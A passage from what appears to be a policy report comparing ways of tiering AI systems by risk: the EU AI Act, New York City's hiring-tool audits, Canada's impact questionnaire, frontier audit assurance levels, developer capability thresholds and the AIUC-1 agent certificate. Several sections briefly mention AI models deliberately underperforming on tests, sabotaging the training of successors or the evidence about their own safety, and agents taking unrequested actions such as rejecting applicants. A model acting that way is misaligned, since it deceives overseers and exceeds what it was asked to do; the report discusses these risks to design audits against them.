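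It is unclear whether such an instruction changes the agent's intended purpose or is only misuse. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, which the manager has not changed, and treats foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. If the instruction is only misuse, the chain may not become a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities and on substantial modifications.

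An agent can also end up performing a listed use without anyone asking it to. If the manager tells it to clear the inbox, it may reject the weaker applicants along the way, even though neither the software company nor the manager intended it to select staff. Classifying the agent by its intended purpose would miss this, but examining what it can access and do would at least have shown that it could read and answer applications.

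### How clear the classes are

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German nonprofit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the Act. It put 18% of them in the high-risk tier and 42% outside it, and could not place the remaining 40%. These figures are out of date because lawmakers settled the four exemption conditions afterwards, but they show why companies wanted official examples.

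The Commission had to publish its guidelines, including the examples, by February 2026, but it released only a draft, in May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

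The European Commission's draft has about 450 numbered paragraphs and settles many ordinary cases. Tools that confirm a lawyer's bar membership or acknowledge an application are exempt, while tools that score interview answers are high-risk. The harder cases depend on whether a system "materially" or "meaningfully" influences a decision. For example, sorting degrees into standard categories is preparatory, but building competence profiles that affect the shortlist is high-risk. The Commission itself makes one mistake, when it describes a tool that organises CVs as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt under either condition, but a provider has to register the one it relies on.

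### For and against a tier set by purpose

With a list of uses, providers don't have to make the estimates that safety analysts disagreed on in the car workshop and the fuel depot studies. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can find its tier without estimating how often the software will discriminate or how much harm that would do. The tier is also the same in every EU country, and the company can plan around it because the list changes only through a formal procedure.

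Tiering by use is also proportionate. The same model may suggest recipes in one product and assess asylum applications in another, and imposing the same duties on both would be wasteful. For harms such as discrimination, the intended use is often the best available evidence of how serious the harm could be. A biased ranking is a nuisance in a recipe app, but in a hiring tool it can deprive someone of a job.

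Purpose is a much poorer guide to what an agent could damage. Annex III covers credit scoring but not refunds, so the bank's refund agent from earlier sections has no listed use. It would have to tell customers that it is an AI and would face few other duties under the Act, whether it could pay out $500 or $5 million. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so lawmakers can fairly leave financial losses to banking rules. But purpose is also a poor guide to harms that the Act does aim to prevent. For example, an office assistant that can read every employee's medical certificates has the same stated purpose as one that can see only the meeting-room calendar.

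The Omnibus contains a model for a broader test. Its new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider can't avoid the ban by stating a different purpose in the manual. Under a similar rule for agents, the tier would depend on which listed uses an agent could foreseeably carry out with its tools and permissions, and whether its safeguards reliably prevent them. The software company could then stay out of the high-risk tier only by making the office agent refuse to rank applicants, and an authority could test whether the agent refuses.

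## New York and Canada: what happens when users classify themselves

The EU's self-exemption is still untested, but New York City employers have been deciding since July 2023 whether the city's law on hiring software applies to them. Canadian federal departments have scored their own automated systems for even longer. In both places, the organisation that uses a system classifies it, even if another company built it.

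### A definition that turns on human discretion

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

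The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces, sets no minimum. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

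A tool comes under the law only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's final rule, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose the supermarket chain from the previous section has stores in New York and its agent scores every applicant:

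| How the chain uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It interviews the ten highest scorers and considers nothing else | Yes |
| The score counts for 40%, experience for 30% and availability for 30% | Yes |
| Each of the three counts for a third | No |
| A manager picks someone, but a low score reverses the choice | Yes |

The agent is the same in all four rows. If its score has the same weight as the other criteria, the law no longer covers it, yet the score may be just as decisive as before. If most applicants have similar experience and can work similar hours, the score will still determine who gets an interview.

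Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says openly that employers "can properly note that they are not covered" as long as human managers play the predominant role. The EU's AI Act does not offer this way out.

The law also does not cover software that searches a pool of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Nor does it cover a formula whose inputs and weights people chose by hand. An employer that decides it is not covered doesn't have to record its reasons or tell anyone.

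The narrow definition was partly a response to employers. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the law would initially have covered most automated hiring tools, but its scope changed late in the drafting. But a broader law would have made some employers pay for annual audits of software that barely affected their choices.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for published audits and notices in autumn 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

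These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is not covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit but be withholding it or have posted it where applicants are unlikely to find it. Some employers send the notices only to people who apply, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

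When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law did influence at least one company. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only about four months after enforcement began. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search that found more audits, 116 in 44 reports by November 2024, but left the same puzzle. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report the paper cites, more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, though such software does not always score people.

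The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. Yet Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

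Employers have a plausible motive for withholding bad results. A published impact ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case, while the city's penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could in theory cost nearly $550,000. A lawsuit can cost much more.

A good ratio may be misleading, because the calculation leaves out applicants whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. In the earlier example, the women's ratio was 0.84. If the tool also rejected ten women who had not stated their sex, the true selection rate for women would be 42 ÷ 110 = 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in this way.

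### What the enforcers looked at

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools.

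Two complaints are poor evidence that employers obeyed the law. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also seldom know enough to complain, because they can't see how much weight an employer gave a score.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and how employers posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology office.

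How DCWP chose the companies is more worrying than the missed problems. It took all 32 from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the sample could not include an employer that had quietly decided the law did not apply to it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, DCWP declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

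Sources disagree about whether the law itself prevents DCWP from investigating proactively. Wright and colleagues write that it gives DCWP no power to do so. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce proactively but rarely did. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, notes that the head of DCWP can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring tools, DCWP could demand records showing how an employer uses the tools' scores.

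Enforcement may soon get stricter. WilmerHale reports that DCWP gained staff, money and a new data analysis division in 2026, under a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A bill introduced in May 2026 would add an AI oversight office to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. More investigators would help against employers that misreport how they use a tool, but not against an employer that gives the tool's score exactly a third of the weight, because the rule allows that.

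### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess any automated system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, such as decisions about benefits. The department fills in a questionnaire, and the answers produce one of four impact levels. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. The Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the government, has changed the weights considerably since an earlier version of the tool:

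| Area | Examples | Maximum before | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, risk that people will exploit the system | 27 | 22 |
| System | Its capabilities, who developed it | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs or keeps learning | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 42 | 52 |
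| Data | Use of personal information, security classification | 44 | 55 |
| Total | | 126 | 169 |

Questions about the system and its algorithm now account for 19% of the points, up from 5%. This makes the questionnaire more sensitive to differences between technologies, although questions about impact and data still account for almost two thirds of the total. Raw scores from different versions can't be compared directly because the maximum has risen, so a score of 65 is 52% of the old maximum but 38% of the new one.

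The percentage of points a system receives determines its level. Level I, little or no impact, covers systems with up to 25%. Level II runs from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV, very high impact, from 76% upwards.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points in total, cover how the department manages the risks, for example whether it consulted the people affected, keeps an audit trail and lets people challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

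Suppose a department wants software to recommend who should get a housing grant, and its answers add up to 94 risk points. That is

94 ÷ 169 = 55.6%,

which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2% of the maximum, the system stays there. If the department changes one answer and earns 62 points, or 80.5%, the score becomes

94 × 0.85 = 79.9, and 79.9 ÷ 169 = 47.3%,

which is Level II. One mitigation point has lowered the level, while the 61 before it had no effect.

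The deduction can lower a system by only one level, and only if its raw score is near the bottom of its original level, which for Level III means about 86 to 99. That keeps a dangerous system from reaching Level I through good paperwork. But the deduction is the same whichever measures earned the points. The housing software might earn it through excellent privacy protection and wide consultation, and still use unreliable income data.

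Another weakness is the instruction that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it favors departments that know less. A department that never asked its supplier whether the software keeps learning could score lower than one that asked and found out that it does.

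The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the scores and the level, and lets departments use it as often as they need. A design team can see early on that an appeals process would reduce the risk, but it can also see that its score is one point too high for a lower level and reconsider an answer.

### What a level requires, and who signs

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor the outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. The requirements for expert review and human involvement in decisions depend on the level.

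The lowest level imposes few requirements, as one published assessment shows. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload give it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The system is at Level I, so it needs no peer review, no analysis of how it affects different groups and no notice to the people concerned. Its mitigation score was too low to earn a deduction from its risk score, but it qualified for Level I without one.

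Peer review begins at Level II. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) allows the reviewers to come from universities, civil society, outside companies or government institutions. A system that drops from Level II to Level I therefore loses its only required outside reviewer, a flaw that safety integrity levels share.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, responsible for completing the assessment and releasing it before the system goes into operation. A named person is therefore accountable for the answers, but that person's programme benefits from the system. The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments that have questions, but the rules don't require it to confirm each system's level before launch.

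A department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower the system's level, even if the department has carried out the measures that the level requires. In the pre-launch assessment, the department can earn mitigation points for measures it has already adopted.

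### What publication achieved

Canadian departments must publish their results on the Open Government Portal, in English and French. The portal includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the software that recognised proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app. A critic can find an answer that looks wrong and work out whether correcting it would change the level, which nobody can do with a New York employer's decision that its tool is not covered.

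Published answers can still be false or too generous. Departments may have to produce supporting documents on request, but readers of the portal mostly have to trust the answers. In an early Research Money article on the scheme, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, a critic named McKelvey also objected that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

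Publication does not reveal missing assessments either. When that article appeared, departments had reportedly submitted only one assessment, and it came from the Treasury Board itself. The portal has since grown, but a reader could identify the gaps only by comparing it with a complete list of the automated systems in use. Canada's better record on openness may also be due partly to its users being government departments, which do not compete for customers and which a minister can order to publish.

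New York's published audits also helped researchers notice the missing data and helped the Comptroller find potential violations that DCWP had overlooked. But the city doesn't collect the audits in one place, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Some employers and auditors erased the record of an old audit by posting a new one at the same address. Publishing also exposed employers to criticism and lawsuits, which others avoided by declaring that the law didn't apply to them.

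Canada handles this better because a department must publish even when the level is low. A law on AI agents could do the same by requiring every organisation that claims a low tier or an exemption to file its reasons in one permanent public register. The EU's database does not include these reasons.

For agents, a regulator could also check the claim that a human decides. The supermarket chain's logs would show how often managers departed from the agent's ranking. If they followed it for 395 of 400 applicants, the score probably counted for more than the official third, though the managers might have made the same choices without it. To find out, the chain could hide the ranking from managers for a random sample of applicants and see whether their choices still matched it.

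## AI Assurance Levels: grading how deeply an AI company is audited

In New York and Canada, outsiders could check little beyond what employers and departments published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see far more of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how thoroughly auditors have examined such a company. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that aims to make these audits effective and universal (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*).

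### From a few weeks to permanent inspection

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Who audits | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems with their safeguards removed, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, staff | Accredited organisations under stricter independence rules | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
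| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, the training data, any process or decision | Several accredited auditors, with money from outside the company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the computing hardware and data centres at short notice | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

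Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

Suppose a company tells its auditors that its new model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, but has secretly trained a more capable model for its own staff. At AAL-1, the auditors run their own private tests on the new model, try to get around its safeguards and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditors would not learn of the second model, because they take the company's word for almost everything else. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call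 such a short engagement an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They might report that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release procedure. These checks catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so the second model could stay hidden.

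AAL-3 is the first level designed to catch most concealment. The auditors monitor the company's computing use and review major decisions as they happen. If the company has to account for its computing power, a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Auditors who find no gap can conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. They could still miss deception involving tampered monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. An oversight body receives the auditors' full reports and can inspect the audit itself.

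AAL-4 is for people who expect the company to cheat. It borrows from arms control and could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Auditors would use hardware that can prove what it has run, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, inspect sites without warning and pay whistleblowers. They could then check whether the company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, even if it tried to hide violations. The company should be able to escape detection only by using entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

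The proposal also addresses a weakness of Common Criteria certificates, which cover only one version of a product. At AAL-3, a certification is automatically downgraded when something material changes. But there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI system yet, and that definition would affect how often a company that updates its models every few weeks is downgraded.

### Progress since January 2026

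The levels had not changed by October, when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarised them. It described audits at AAL-2 and above as the broadest in scope that anyone had called for, to its authors' knowledge. Practice has moved more slowly than the January timetable. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which is close to AAL-1. By then, chief executives of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting evaluators inside their companies, and in November OpenAI named its first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such access could support a deeper audit, but AAL-3 also requires that auditors have the authority to examine anything and be paid from outside the company.

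Staff are probably scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Among the best-known nonprofits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20. A multiyear AAL-3 audit of even one large developer could occupy a large share of the staff at such an organisation.

Demand is also uneven. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). But signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared.

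### The table that is missing

The AALs grade audits but don't specify which level each company needs, and Brundage and colleagues only partly answer that question. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They think it is neither desirable nor realistic to be much more prescriptive yet.

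Part of their reasoning is that if a law demanded more audits than qualified people could carry out, auditors would have to rush them. This is a good reason not to require AAL-3 or AAL-4 now, since a requirement that nobody can meet would produce either no audits or fake ones. It is a weaker reason for leaving open which risks would eventually call for those levels.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that any threshold will become outdated. Regulators measured a model's capability by the computing power used in its initial training, but developers then gained more from later training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. The paper's authors would rather have new institutions, such as an equivalent of the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, keep the thresholds up to date. But a table can be provisional. Canada has substantially reweighted its questionnaire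 for automated decisions, and departments still get a level from it.

Cost matters too, because a small company might abandon a product if it had to pay for an audit. For the largest developers this carries little weight. Moving from a $500,000 audit at AAL-1 to a $1 million audit at AAL-2 costs another $500,000. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the deeper audit pays for itself once it lowers the probability of that accident by

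$500,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points.

Brundage and colleagues could have offered a method for choosing an assurance level without prescribing the level for each company. IEC 61508 requires a plant's operator to derive a safety integrity level from the risk, but doesn't prescribe the level for any particular plant. The method could have used two factors that *Frontier AI Auditing* already weighs, the harm from a mistaken audit and the company's temptation to cut corners.

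Brundage and colleagues' two recommendations instead depend on how advanced a developer is relative to its competitors. A model that was state of the art 13 months ago no longer counts as frontier AI if progress has continued, even though it is as capable as when it was released. A specialised model with dangerous biological abilities may never qualify, because the definition is based on general capability. Brundage and colleagues recognise this second gap and suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

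### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Leading developers already have capability thresholds for particular risks, which they apply to their own models. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do, and a model that crosses it is supposed to get stronger safeguards. A higher AAL instead means a closer examination of the company, whatever its models can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

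| Threshold | When a model crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep filters on the model's use and protections against theft |
| New types of such weapons | It can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
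| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log all critical development work and have an outside expert review the published risk report |

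The third threshold is the most relevant to agents because it depends on how a system is used as well as its skill. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that can act somewhat autonomously. The same model could therefore move closer to the threshold when somebody gives it more permissions. For now, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a system might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

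Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. Version 2.2, from May 2025, gave the final decision to the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under the first versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the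 pace of development.

That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't justify letting a developer judge whether it has crossed a threshold, because an outside body could judge that without ordering anyone to pause. Anthropic seems to agree, since its policy suggests that third parties should ideally determine which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' safety arguments are adequate.

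Developers sometimes make decisions that cost them money. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. It was the first time OpenAI had done so for any model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

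But the companies that apply these thresholds can also rewrite them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which gives it a reason to care where the threshold lies. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

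Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can see when it changes a threshold, but they cannot stop it from doing so.

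### One audited developer, many different agents

If the developer of the model behind the bank's refund agent passes an AAL-3 audit, the bank has good reason to believe the developer's claims about the model and its safeguards. But the audit doesn't cover the bank's own refund limit, the accounts it has connected or the instructions it has written. Another bank might use the same model and let it pay out $5 million instead of $500. The two agents would belong in different risk tiers, even though the same AAL-3 audit applies to the model behind both.

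Brundage and colleagues leave such customers out. They focus on developers because improving one model benefits every product built on it, and they expect other assessments to cover particular uses. They also limit their scheme to models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, stay with the developer, so a bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers is largely outside the proposal.

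The developer's audit matters more to the bank where other protections are weaker. If ordinary code blocks every refund above $500, that limit holds even if the model behaves badly. No comparable limit governs what the agent tells customers about their legal rights, so there the bank depends much more on evidence about the model. The bank also needs to know that it is using the version the auditors examined, which is no longer the case if it trains the model further on its own data.

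The bank could set its agent's tier first and then require a minimum AAL from the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for governments, which could demand a specified level before buying AI for health care or defence. They add that an audit of a company that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if auditors have examined that model too. The bank would therefore need evidence from the developer's auditors and from someone else who has examined the agent as the bank has set it up.

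## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents already on sale

The bank in the earlier examples needs someone to examine both its refund agent and the developer of the underlying model. AIUC-1 is a private standard for examining agents, and companies can already buy a certificate under it. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers the certificate useful evidence but has serious doubts about how AIUC has organised it.

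### Fifty-one requirements and no tiers

In July 2026 AIUC sent its requirements to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. The list has 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has merged two of them into others, so 51 remain:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers |
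| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The compliance software vendor Aguardic counted 49 requirements in an earlier edition. AIUC has since added two, on leaked passwords and on insecure code written by agents, so it seems to be keeping up with how agents are used.

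Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may have. For tool calls, the company should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log every call, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Some whole requirements are optional too, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, letting users stop or redirect it, running a quality management system, and documenting how the system works. Aguardic reports that some of the security requirements are also optional. A certified agent may therefore take sensitive actions without human approval and give users no way to stop it, although AIUC expects companies to plan for failures, for example by being able to freeze the system.

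The agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context determine which requirements apply. An agent that never writes code should not need safeguards for generated code. But AIUC-1 has no tiers based on how much damage an agent could do. AIUC's example in the filing is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would show that its agent can use only approved tools and has transaction limits, and a tester would try to make the agent break these restrictions. But the standard doesn't specify how thorough the test must be for a given limit, so an agent that can refund $500 and one that can refund $5 million could earn the same certificate.

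The published requirements don't set a maximum failure rate either. They require tests, records of the results and remediation, so a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how often the agent failed. Each company also writes its own list of risks, with severity levels, and this list partly determines what the outside testers look for. A company that leaves out a risk, or rates it as mild, may get an easier test.

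### From scope to certificate

Suppose the software company behind the bank's refund agent wants a certificate. It first decides which of its agents to submit. Schellman, an audit firm, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is sensible, but a company that wants a certificate quickly could start with the safest.

The company then chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor. Schellman (2026) became the first in February, and Sensiba (2026), a US accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. BSI, the British standards body, also audits policies, processes and operational controls for the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba says the auditor must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

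AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Sensiba reports that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make it misbehave. AIUC then reviews the auditor's work and the test results, and issues the certificate. The company can also buy insurance for the agent from AIUC.

The whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent. An EAL4 evaluation under the Common Criteria used to take one to two years. The AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the technical tests are repeated at least every three months. The tests cover attacks, harmful or off-topic outputs, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and the risks on the company's own list.

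Speed matters for agents, because a certificate that took two years to issue would describe an agent that no longer exists. But even three months between tests is a long time. During that time, AIUC-1 relies on the company to decide which changes need approval and to name the employee who approves them. The standard's examples of such changes include a new model, a rewritten main prompt and the removal of a guardrail, but they don't mention permissions. If the bank's limit went from $500 to $2,000 the day after a test, it might be three months before anyone outside the two companies examined the change.

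AIUC gave the FSB better advice on reassessment than it put in its own standard. The list it gave the FSB of changes that should prompt a reassessment includes changes to permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds. AIUC should add those to its standard.

The two requirements on misuse, which cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, depend on a different company. The main evidence AIUC asks for is the model developer's own test results. An audit under the AI Assurance Levels would be a better source, since it could check those results independently.

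### What BlackLine's customers can learn

On 18 November 2026, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Customers learn from this that BlackLine has put at least part of its product through an audit and adversarial tests, which is more than they learn from most vendors' assurances.

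But "platform" is a broad word. Being first in a category is good marketing, but a finance director would still want to know which agents the auditor examined, whether they can post entries to the accounts or only propose them, and whether a customer can connect tools that the tests did not include.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. Zeltser also suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also look closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

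AIUC largely agrees about the limits of certificates. It told the FSB that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a financial institution has configured a system properly for its own use, and that the institution must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bank would still need a separate test of its own refund limit, as it would after an audit of the model's developer.

### Objections to AIUC's role

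Zeltser's first objection is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose what to submit as one and which tools, data flows and settings to include. Vendors of IT products had similar freedom under the Common Criteria. AIUC could fix much of this by using the definition it proposed to the FSB, in which an "agentic system" is the complete system through which agents operate and may include tools, permissions, memory, other agents and human oversight. If the standard required vendors to submit all of that, they would find it much harder to leave out the payment system.

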